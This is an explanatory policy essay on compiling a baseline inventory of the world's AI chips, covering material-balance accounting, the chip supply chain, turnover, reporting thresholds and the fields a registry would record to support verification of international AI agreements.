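# Baseline Inventories of AI Compute: Counting the World's AI Chips While They Can Still Be Traced

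## What a baseline inventory of AI chips is

A baseline inventory is a dated count of the world's artificial intelligence (AI) chips, with their owners and locations. If governments agree to limit how companies train AI systems, each party will have to declare what hardware it holds. The others will find it hard to judge that declaration without an earlier independent count to compare it with.

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors for training and running AI models, which mostly involves doing huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. The main families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (named for the graphics processors they descend from), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct and Huawei's Ascend. These five companies had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research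 organisation that collects data on AI hardware and spending.

### Why an agreement on training would count chips

Training a large model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the input governments can most readily control. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, but chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to supply. Large collections of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. One chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, so 10,000 draw about 10 megawatts, and by Epoch AI's rule of thumb the data centre around them needs roughly twice that. The paper adds that compute is easy to quantify and that very few firms control the early steps of its production. The measures it sketches include an international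 registry of AI chips.

The number of chips also affects what a developer can train. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips. Better chips account for about 27% and longer training runs for the remaining third, so a count of chips alone would miss much of what drives that growth.

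The case for counting chips depends on dangerous training continuing to need a lot of hardware. Sastry and colleagues concede that better algorithms erode this need, and that some narrow but harmful models take little compute. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore consider only uses of thousands of chips for several months. They say inspectors have to confirm that declared uses of compute follow the rules and check that there are no undeclared uses, including in hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. An inventory mostly helps with the hidden hardware. It doesn't show what a declared chip is computing, so inspectors need other methods for that, such as monitoring devices on or beside the chips.

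### Why later checks need an opening number

Inspectors of nuclear material have an equation for this kind of problem, the material balance. The version in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* amounts to:

inventory difference = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the stock that should be there according to the records. The closing stock is what a physical count finds.

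A hypothetical country owns 10,000 AI chips on the day an agreement begins. Its initial declaration, the first formal statement of what it holds, lists 7,000. The other 3,000 are in a building the inspectors don't know about. From then on, the country honestly reports every chip it buys or scraps, and inspectors count the chips at the declared sites each year.

| Year | Opening stock | Added | Removed | Counted at year's end | Difference |
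|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 13,000 | 0 |

The accounts balance, and they would keep balancing for as long as the country kept the building secret. The hidden 3,000 chips are missing from both the opening stock and the count, so they cancel out, and each year's closing figure carries the omission into the next. If someone had used sales records to put the country's stock at 10,000 on the opening day, the first year's sum would be (10,000 + 4,000 − 1,000) − 10,000, which leaves 3,000 chips to explain.

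Yearly reports are still useful without a sound opening number. If the country moved 500 of its declared chips into the secret building during the second year, the count would come up 500 short. But even accurate yearly reports cannot reveal chips that were left out of the opening number.

Chips suit this arithmetic better than uranium does because they can be counted individually. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear material, distinguishes bulk material, such as powders, from separate items, such as fuel assemblies, in its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022). It expects a small difference for bulk material, because no measurement is exact. For items, the difference should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Such a result doesn't necessarily mean cheating, since a chip that burned out and was recycled without paperwork would leave the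 same gap as a stolen one.

A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The declaration in the example is correct, since all 7,000 chips are where the country said they were, but it is incomplete. Nuclear inspectors learned the importance of the difference between correctness and completeness in the early 1990s, after undeclared material was found in states whose declared sites they had been checking.

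Stock is the number of chips at a given date, and flow is the number added or removed over a period. Sales records measure flow, so estimating the stock from them requires adding up years of sales and subtracting the chips that have since failed or gone out of service. Epoch AI does not subtract these chips from its total, arguing that sales have grown so fast that retired chips make up only a small share. That is reasonable for a world total but less safe for a single owner with old equipment.

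Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of an item since someone first counted it, so inspectors don't have to count it again. The IAEA relies on it when fuel stays sealed in a reactor core between yearly inspections, and inspectors leave the fuel alone until the core opens. According to *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions* (2014), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, any conclusion about a state depends on confidence that such a record was attained and then maintained. Inspectors have no such record for most AI chips already in use. Without one, anyone counting those chips later would have to work backwards from surviving traces, an approach known in the nuclear field as nuclear archaeology.

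### A common unit for unlike chips

AI chips differ so much in computing capacity that a plain count can mislead, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so one million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia's share of the market depends on the unit used. By the end of 2025 it had made about half of all the AI chips sold, but those chips provided more than 66% of the computing capacity.

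H100e is based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. Memory and the speed of links between chips also affect real performance, and Epoch AI has since built an index that includes both. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *AI chips* page that capacity for running AI agents, measured by this index, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Parties to an agreement that used H100e alone could therefore misjudge how fast some uses were expanding.

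A baseline inventory needs the number of chips as well as their total in H100e, because the material balance works only on countable things. If an owner secretly swapped 23 H100s for 10 TPUv7s, the H100e total would not change.

### From the designer to the data centre

An AI chip passes through perhaps seven firms in turn, with few firms operating at the early stages and many at the later ones.

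Chips from the five designers in Epoch AI's database make up the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Some designers use an intermediary. Google sets the architecture of its TPUs, and Broadcom, another chip company, does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or about 2 million H100e. The design step leaves the best public record because listed companies report revenue every quarter, though in varying detail. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) sets out the methods behind Epoch AI's database. For Nvidia, it starts from a separate line for AI computing in the company's accounts and from Nvidia's own totals for two generations of chip. AMD reports its AI chips together with ordinary server processors, and Google publishes no TPU volumes, so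 the paper infers the numbers for both companies from prices and partners' statements.

Foundries make the processor itself, and one of them, Taiwan's TSMC, fabricates nearly all AI chips, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. According to the notes to a draft treaty on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants run the manufacturing process behind most AI chips. TSMC relies on a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML, for the lithography machines that print the finest features. The main exception to TSMC's dominance is Huawei, whose chips now come from a separate Chinese manufacturing chain, although it used TSMC's processors until the United States tightened its export controls. A foundry's order book would show how many wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) each customer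 bought, but it is a commercial secret.

Three memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply most high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI describes HBM as the most expensive component of an AI chip and perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. The notes on If Anyone Builds It point out that a large amount of HBM would also help an inspector tell an AI chip from a phone chip.

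Packagers join the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC also does this for most AI chips. Outsiders can sometimes estimate output from reports of how TSMC divides its packaging capacity among customers, with mixed success. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used such figures to forecast 1.1 to 1.4 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips for that year. You et al. now think that forecast was too low and put the year's shipments at about 2 million.

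Server builders mount the finished chips in computers, commonly eight to a machine for the H100. The supply chain starts to become less concentrated at this stage. You et al. cite a 2023 estimate that servers packaged by Nvidia brought in about 20% of its data-centre revenue. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold most of the rest. Their invoices and shipping papers link particular machines to particular buyers, which no public source does.

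Distributors and resellers handle many of the remaining sales, and none of them is as dominant as TSMC is in chip manufacturing. Each additional intermediary makes it easier to divert chips, which means moving them from their declared buyer or destination to another without authorisation. It also makes it easier to disguise diversion through transshipment, the often legal practice of sending goods through a third country on the way to their final destination. When a chip crosses a border, the exporting and importing countries may each record it. Researchers compare these two sets of records, called mirror trade data, to find gaps. In October 2026, Epoch AI opened a database that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI chips.

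Most chips end up in data centres, large buildings whose growth researchers can follow through satellite images and company statements. Using this method, You and colleagues estimate that Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about one million Trainium2 chips by the start of 2026. Finding chips in a building doesn't show who owns them, because companies rent computing capacity to one another. Nvidia's own cloud service, for example, mostly runs on chips that Nvidia has sold and then rented back.

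The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would monitor the stages of this chain that involve few companies, which are memory production, fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly. Its notes describe production as "relatively easy to monitor". That may be right for new chips, but a baseline inventory covers chips that have already left the factory. Records from the early stages can give a good total, but the owners and locations of the chips are in the records of hundreds or thousands of later buyers and sellers.

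### Who counts the chips now

No complete official inventory of the world's AI chips appears to exist. The registry that Sastry and colleagues described in 2024 was a proposal, and published official figures are partial. For example, the US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, a quarter of the roughly 800,000 estimated by You and colleagues, who suggest that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

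The most complete public counts of AI chips come from independent researchers, especially Epoch AI, which publishes its methods and its data on sales by designer, chip model and period. Commercial analysts also make estimates, but often share the underlying numbers only with their clients. Epoch AI's figures fall well short of a baseline inventory, which would also record who owns the chips and where they are.

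They are also estimates, because most makers do not consistently disclose exact sales. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central figure. An equally uncertain outside estimate of the invented country's stock, centered on the true 10,000 chips, would run from about 6,700 to 15,000, so the false declaration of 7,000 would fall inside it. To detect the false declaration, the inspectors would need data closer to the vendors' own sales records.

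## Whether the count has to be made now

Inspectors could ask vendors for their sales records in any year, so the need for those records doesn't show that anyone has to start counting now. The case for urgency combines claims from several works, none of which makes the whole argument:

1. Chip accounting needs an opening stock. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that governments locate chips at an initial point in time and then make sure they stay under monitoring.
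2. Few companies make AI chips today, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), but this may change. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that hardware is more likely to spread, and supply bottlenecks to loosen, the longer governments wait.
3. Records and memories decay. Scher and colleagues would trace owners through sales records from "the previous few years" and interviews with people who build and run data centres. Both get worse with age, because companies discard files that the law no longer requires them to keep, and staff move on.
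4. Smuggling, resale and new producers keep adding chips that outsiders can't trace. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and they want governments to watch the repair trade and informal resellers as well.
5. Each year of delay therefore makes the eventual count less accurate.

Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the work that must start early. Scher and colleagues want governments to begin tracking chips today and to know the location of every cluster above 1,000 H100e before an agreement takes effect.

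### Whether the window is closing

The evidence that chip production will soon disperse is fairly weak. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that the window of concentrated manufacturing is narrowing. But Ansari is writing about building monitoring and control features into chips, which would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and perhaps another 4 years to spread widely. Counting chips needs no new hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, think the supply chain is "unlikely to disperse in the coming years". They point out that no other company can match TSMC's advanced packaging in scale or yield. Huawei's separate production chain is the obvious exception to this concentration.

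Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An inventory could therefore cover more of the stock with reports from just these five companies.

The chips outside those companies still became harder to count, because there were many more of them. The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* add up to about 2.5 million H100e sold by the end of March 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at more than 15 million by early 2026. So the capacity outside those companies grew from roughly 0.9 million H100e to roughly 4.4 million, even as its share of the total fell.

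Growth of this kind makes counting more work, but it doesn't destroy the records of earlier sales. If every sales record survived, a researcher in 2029 could add up sales to the end of 2026 and get the same total as a researcher doing it now. Delay reduces accuracy only where files disappear, people forget, or a chip has changed hands so often that nobody can trace it. The argument therefore depends more on the claim that records decay than on the claim about market structure, but the claim about decay has less published evidence. It is plausible, especially for small resellers that close or change their names, but the speed of the decay could be anything from negligible to severe.

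### The turnover objection

A count made now may soon describe only a small part of the stock. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, and today's stock is 100 units of capacity, the next three years look like this:

100 × 2.5 = 250 after one year

250 × 2.5 = 625 after two years

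625 × 2.5 ≈ 1,563 after three years

Today's chips would then provide 100 of those 1,563 units, or about 6% (1/2.5³). Sales and stock grow at the same rate only after sales have grown at a steady rate for some time. That condition roughly holds, since Epoch AI separately estimates that total capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year.

Past sales show the same effect. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates give about 1.6 million H100e sold in 2022 and 2023. Two years later those chips made up only about a tenth of the total of more than 15 million, even if none had failed. They made up more of the stock by number, about 3.2 million out of 20 million chips, or 16%, because newer chips are more powerful. A material balance counts chips rather than capacity, so a baseline goes out of date somewhat more slowly than the 6% suggests. (The 2022 and 2023 figures cover only Nvidia and Google, so the true shares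 were probably a little higher.)

The objection gets stronger the longer an agreement takes. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from an Oxford research group, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing if governments adopted them today, but that five years of serious effort would make verification possible. After five years of 2.5-fold annual growth, today's chips would provide about 1% of the world's capacity.

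Nobody knows whether sales will keep growing at this rate. They grew about sixfold in 2023, before growth slowed to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. With 2-fold growth a year, today's chips would make up 12.5% of the stock after three years, compared with about 4% with 3-fold growth.

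An abrupt change would matter more than either of these. If sales grow at the current rate for one year and then stay level, the stock reaches 250 at the end of that year, with about 51 sold in the last quarter. Eight more quarters at that level add about 409, bringing the total to 659, of which today's chips make up 15%.

| What happens to sales | Stock after three years (today = 100) | Share that exists today |
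|---|---|---|
| They keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 1,563 | 6% |
| They grow for one year, then stay level | 659 | 15% |
| They grow for one year, then stop | 250 | 40% |
| They stop now | 100 | 100% |

### A freeze on production

The bottom two rows of the table correspond to a freeze on production, which some proposals for an AI agreement include. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt the production of new chips if they had to, because so few factories, packaging plants and memory makers are involved. Existing chips would then remain important until they wore out.

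A production freeze strengthens the case for counting now only if it comes soon. If governments stopped production in 2029, after three more years of growth, today's chips would make up 6% of the stock, so inspectors would mostly need a baseline for 2029.

Koopmanschap and Barten also explain why old chips could matter a lot even if they were a tiny share of the total stock. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they have to search for hidden hardware only once, when the agreement begins. All the hidden chips would then be ones made before the agreement.

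### A limit set in absolute numbers

The 6% figure is also misleading if an agreement limits training by an absolute amount of computing. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations in AI training). They estimate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the limit:

| Hidden cluster (H100e) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
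|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 117 days |

These times don't depend on how many other chips exist. A cluster of 10,000 H100e is less than 0.07% of a stock of 15 million. After three years of 2.5-fold annual growth, it would be about 0.004%, but it would still pass the limit in just over a day. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to keep improving the models that a given amount of computing can produce. A hidden cluster could therefore become more dangerous with age, although it would fall further behind the largest legal ones.

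This reply shows that a small hidden share is dangerous, but not that a baseline could find it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unexplained, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 H100s.

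A world count of that quality can set an upper bound on the size of a secret cluster, but it can't rule out a cluster big enough to break the rules. To do that, inspectors would need a more exact count or other ways of searching. Satellites can find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100e, because the cooling equipment stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten think detection gets much harder below that size, although they admit their cut-off rests on a single open-source analysis.

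### What a one-off count would miss

Delay can increase the number of chips the count misses without increasing the percentage it misses. Suppose 5% of the chips sold each year go to owners nobody can identify. In a stock of 100 units, 5 would be untraced today. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year for three years, 78 of 1,563 would be untraced. The error would still be 5%, but there would be more than 15 times as much hidden capacity.

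If investigators tracked down the owners of all 5 units now and then stopped, 73 of the 78 would still be missing in three years. If they instead recorded every sale from now on but never traced the present 5, only those 5 would be missing. In this example, the continuing record is far more useful than a one-time count. An early count makes most sense as the first entry in such a record, and it matters most if the untraced share is rising, as it would if more chips went through resellers or new producers.

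### How long chips last

The calculations so far assume that chips never leave the stock. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though exact figures are controversial, and that many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. The precise lifetime hardly matters for the turnover objection. If a third of today's chips were gone in three years, today's chips would make up about 4% of the stock at that point instead of about 6%.

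Lifetimes matter more to inspectors comparing declared chips with sales records, since a dishonest owner could report a working chip as scrap. Suppose sales records show that a country bought 10,000 chips three years ago. About 9,400 should remain if chips wear out at 2% a year, but only about 7,300 if they wear out at 10%. A country that declared 7,300 might be honest or might be hiding about 2,100 chips, and inspectors who didn't know the true rate couldn't tell which.

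Published studies of failures don't settle the rate, because they mostly measure interruptions. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large computing system with three types of Nvidia chip. It projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% extra hardware to cover for machines that are out of action. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), an H100 runs for less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100. The same paper gives 56.6 hours as the peak average time between failures in a cluster of 3,000 GPUs. That works out at about 155 failures a year, or one for every 19 chips.

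Many failures stop a job without destroying a chip, so that last figure does not mean that 5% of chips are lost each year. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model on 992 A100s, it had to restart more than 105 times in two months, or about once every 14 hours. If a chip had been destroyed each time, Meta would have lost over a tenth of them.

Uncertainty about failures is a reason to count early, while most of the chips are young and few can plausibly have failed. Inspectors could then ask for proof each time an owner removed a chip from its records. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that officials can certify their destruction and nobody can repair them for use elsewhere. Spare chips are also a reason to start from sales records, because they use no electricity on the shelf and inspectors who looked only for power use would miss them.

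### Objections that don't depend on growth

Governments may never sign the agreement the count is meant to support. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will did not yet exist. Without an agreement, the count would still have some value, for example to officials enforcing export controls, but the cost of a full inventory would be hard to justify on that basis.

The usual reply is that better verification makes agreements more likely. Harack and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which became possible partly because new ways of verifying missiles had widened the political options. That is reasonable, but both sides already wanted to limit the missiles that treaty covered. A chip inventory could remove one obstacle to a deal without giving anyone a reason to want a deal.

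A poor baseline could also be worse than none. The country in the earlier example owned 10,000 chips and declared 7,000. If an early count had missed the same 3,000 chips, perhaps because the country bought them through a reseller that kept no records, the baseline would match the false declaration and seem to confirm it. Publishing the count would also show a country that wanted to cheat exactly how many chips it had to declare. The compilers could reduce this risk by publishing ranges, stating which channels they couldn't see, and keeping the detailed evidence private until the declarations came in.

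Some governments would also worry that an inventory could be used as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow, as a last resort, limited military action against a state that was building superintelligence, and they mention narrowly targeted airstrikes. A government that read the draft would have good reason to keep the locations of its data centres secret. Harack and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between transparency and security and call it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

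The danger added by a list depends on the site. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had already used public sources to locate buildings holding about 15% of the world's AI chips. An enemy would learn little about those sites from an inventory, but much more about smaller or military ones. The opening number in a material balance can be a national total, so the compilers of an early count could record owners and quantities and leave out the addresses of sensitive sites. Inspectors would eventually need those addresses, but a state could hand them over when it joined the agreement, in exchange for the same information from the others.

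### When an early count is worth its cost

The value of a one-off count depends mostly on when an agreement begins. At the current rate of growth, today's chips would make up 40% of capacity after one year and 16% after two. A careful count now could be very useful if governments might reach a deal or freeze production within about two years. An emergency deal would fit this case, because governments would have to use existing methods. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start physical inspections immediately, given access to the data centres. If governments instead waited years for purpose-built verification hardware, a count from 2026 would be mostly out of date.

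A running record can be worth starting even when an agreement looks unlikely. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry in which producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of an advanced chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that manufacturers report production volumes and sales to an international body, whose inspectors would check the reports against customs and shipping documents. Either registry would need an opening count of the chips buyers already own, and would then keep that count up to date.

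Collecting sales records from a few chip designers and the main server builders costs much less than sending inspectors to thousands of buildings. Governments may not be able to collect these records later if companies have thrown them away. But governments can postpone the inspections until a deal is close, because an inspector can count the chips in a known building in any year.

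## What the inventory should record

Whoever compiles an early count has to decide what to write down before asking anyone for records.

### Which chips to include

Many processors can do the arithmetic that AI needs, including the graphics cards in gaming computers, so the inventory needs a rule for which of them to count. The usual rule is a performance threshold. US export controls measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), and Scher and colleagues use the same measure in their draft agreement:

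TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second, not counting the speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. Each operation is one multiplication and one addition, so the formula counts it twice. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. An H100 does about 494.5 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Many chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but multiplying by the bit length cancels this out, so their TPP is roughly the same in either format.

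The older A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so its TPP is 4,992, a little under a third of the H100's. The US export rules of October 2023 set their main threshold at 4,800, just low enough to include the A100. An inventory that counted only chips with at least half an H100's performance would miss A100s, even though Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 of them.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that a group of governments define the threshold with tests such as MLPerf, a standard set of AI tasks on which chipmakers time their hardware. Such tests measure real performance more closely than TPP does. But someone has to run them, including on old chip models that their makers no longer test, while TPP can be calculated from a specification sheet.

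A threshold based only on speed also encourages companies to design chips that fall just below it. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, does less than a sixth as many operations per second as an H100 but has more memory, 96 GB against 80 GB. Scher and colleagues therefore propose registering any cluster with more than 16 H100e of computing capacity or more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount on 16 H100s. Fourteen H20s would exceed the memory threshold with only about 2 H100e of capacity.

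The proposal sets the threshold at 16 H100s partly because that many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own them, and partly because they would take about two years to reach the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. It acknowledges that the threshold may be hard to enforce, since it is unclear how easily governments could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and finding clusters of fewer than 100 may become quite difficult.

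An owner could also divide 1,000 H100s into 63 lots of at most 16 and report none of them. The draft forbids this, but inspectors who relied on owners' reports wouldn't detect it. A sensible solution is a lower reporting threshold for sellers than for owners. Nvidia already has records of its sales, so listing every data-centre chip would take little extra work. A university with one eight-chip server, if it had to report too, would need to start a new reporting process for a machine that could hardly be used to break the rules.

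### What to count, and on which date

Individual chips are the best unit to count, because an owner can't divide or combine them. The inventory should define a chip as the finished package. Nvidia's B200, for example, has two pieces of silicon in one package, so a foundry counting pieces of silicon would report twice as many chips as Nvidia.

Servers are easier to count than chips because there are fewer of them. But technicians can remove chips from a server, so a server count gives an accurate chip total only if every slot is full.

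Clusters matter most for training, but an owner can create or break up a cluster by changing the cables between machines. Scher and colleagues therefore use clusters only to decide who has to report, and the register would list individual chips. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count as a cluster, but two would not. Machines in different buildings would also form a cluster if the links between them were faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is more than an ordinary internet connection provides.

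All entries need to describe holdings on the same date. Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days to submit its register and require an update at least every 90 days. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by about 35% in 120 days. If one country counted on the first day and another on the last, their figures wouldn't be comparable, and a chip the first country sold to the second in between could be counted twice.

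There is a good case for setting the inventory's reference date in the past, such as at the end of the previous quarter. Vendors would have closed their accounts for the period, and owners couldn't hide chips in anticipation of the count. The drawback is that inspectors would have to work out past holdings by counting the chips in a building today, subtracting those that had arrived since the reference date and adding those that had left.

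### Chips that aren't running

At 2.5-fold growth a year, the world's AI computing capacity grows by about 3.5% every two weeks. If new chips take two weeks to get from the factory to their first data centre, about that share of capacity is in transit on any given day. To count each chip exactly once, an inventory could keep it on the sender's account until the receiver confirms its arrival. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, would put a time limit on transit. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before any planned move, and inspectors could watch it.

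The inventory should count chips in storage because their owners can install them at any time. Scher and colleagues would treat a broken chip as a working one until officials certified its destruction, and would forbid owners to salvage its parts without permission. This would stop owners from reporting good chips as scrap, but it would overstate available capacity unless the inventory also recorded each chip's status. Lost and stolen chips should stay on the list too, because someone may be using them.

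Baker suggests storing retired chips until they are obsolete, as an alternative to having inspectors watch their destruction. This only works if old chips become useless, which better algorithms could delay.

An inventory of finished chips would also miss unassembled parts. A country could stockpile processors and high-bandwidth memory, declare no chips on the chosen date, and assemble the parts afterwards. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the factories that make these parts, but their register would list only finished chips. The inventory could estimate how many chips the parts would make. For example, if a chip needs one processor and five memory stacks, a company with 100,000 processors and 300,000 stacks has enough memory for only 60,000 chips.

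The inventory should have a separate line estimating how many chips could be made from unassembled parts, because processors without memory can't train anything and manufacturing faults would reduce the number of working chips. This estimate matters most for countries that are short of one component, since a single large purchase could let them turn their idle parts into chips.

### The fields

| Field | What it is for |
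|---|---|
| Model | Gives the chip's speed and memory, and shows which vendor's records to check |
| Identifier | Distinguishes one chip from another of the same model, usually by serial number |
| Quantity | Supplies the number for the material balance |
| Owner | Links the chips to sales records and to whoever can sell them |
| Location | Shows inspectors where to go and which government has authority there |
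| Operator | Identifies who runs the machines and knows which customers rent them |
| Status | Separates installed chips from those in storage, in transit, broken or missing |
| Date | Gives the day on which the entry was correct |
| Source | Shows whether the entry comes from an invoice, a customs form, an owner's statement or an inspector's count |

Each entry should record its source, because an early inventory would combine vendors' files with estimates and news reports, and its users would need to know which figures they could rely on. This field is easy to overlook because in most proposals owners or manufacturers declare their own chips, which makes the source obvious.

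### Three national totals

A country's total depends on whether the inventory assigns chips by location, by owner or by user. Suppose countries A and B have 130,000 chips between them:

| Chips | Located in | Owned by a company from | Used by a developer from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | A | A | A |
| 30,000 | A | B | B |
| 50,000 | B | A | B |
| 10,000 | B | B | A |

Country A has 70,000 chips if counted by location, 90,000 by ownership and 50,000 by use. Countries A and B have 130,000 chips in total, but their reports add up to that number only if both use the same method. If A reported by location and B by ownership, the total would be 110,000, because the 30,000 chips that B's company keeps in A would be counted twice and the 50,000 that A's company keeps in B would be left out.

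Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI development takes place on rented chips, and that outside China a few cloud providers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own most of the data centres that can train large models. A regulator who knows where the chips are and who owns them therefore knows little about who is training what.

Location is probably the best basis for a state's initial declaration, because a government can send inspectors to buildings on its own territory. Scher and colleagues use it, making each state responsible for the clusters in its jurisdiction. But vendors' records mostly show who bought the chips, so a declaration also needs to name the owner before it can be checked against them. The user is the hardest to record, because a customer may rent 5,000 chips on Monday and stop on Friday. An inventory could list the customers with large contracts on the chosen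 date and leave the rest to the operators' logs. An inventory that records location, owner and user can be totaled by any of them, so the compiler doesn't have to choose one in advance.

### What published proposals would record

Baker's appendix on chip accounting describes a treaty under which states would tell an international organisation about their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Baker presents it to show that methods like those in nuclear agreements could work, not to recommend it. The registry that Sastry and colleagues describe would be a ledger of transfers, like Belfield's.

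| | Baker, 2023 | Sastry and colleagues, 2024 | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips included | Cutting-edge AI chips | New cutting-edge chips for AI supercomputers | High-performance chips, from manufacture | Old and new chips in clusters above the limit |
| Model or specifications | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Identifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Where available |
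| Location | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Owner | Not listed | Yes, from transfers | Yes, with past owners | Not listed |
| Use | Not listed | Separate reports from cloud providers | Declared purpose | Separate monitoring |

Scher and colleagues' register has no owner field, which is a weakness because they also want inspectors to check declarations against sales records. Inspectors could probably get the owners' names from the operators, but including the names in the register would make it easier to check.

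The proposals from 2023 and 2024 are best suited to chips that manufacturers haven't made yet. Baker assumes that every chip has a unique identifier built in. Sastry and colleagues would add one during production, but say it is still unclear how to do this cheaply and without damaging the chip. Convergence Analysis, a research group that examined a possible US registry in 2024, argued that the US government would need to work with only two or three manufacturers, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. Nvidia's share of all AI chips is much lower because Google and Amazon mostly rent out access to their own chips instead of selling them. A registry of sales would miss those chips.

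Scher and colleagues' 2025 proposal is better suited to a baseline because it includes chips that people already own, sets a deadline for listing them and accepts whatever identifiers they have. It would also record how the chips are connected, which helps show whether they could train a large model together.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, from the same year, still begins at the factory. Its main addition is two sets of records. One would list each factory's production and sales, and the other would track each chip's later owners and locations. Inspectors could compare the factories' total with the number of chips tracked individually, and a shortfall in the second count would suggest missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 plan, with its single search for old chips, combines the two approaches.

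### A specimen entry

An entry for a fictional site with 10,000 chips might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Northmoor 1, country A, with coordinates |
| Model | Nvidia H100, 80 GB |
| Quantity | 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers |
| Identifiers | 9,200 serial numbers; none yet for 800 chips |
| Owner | Ashdown Leasing, country B |
| Operator | Northmoor Cloud, country A |
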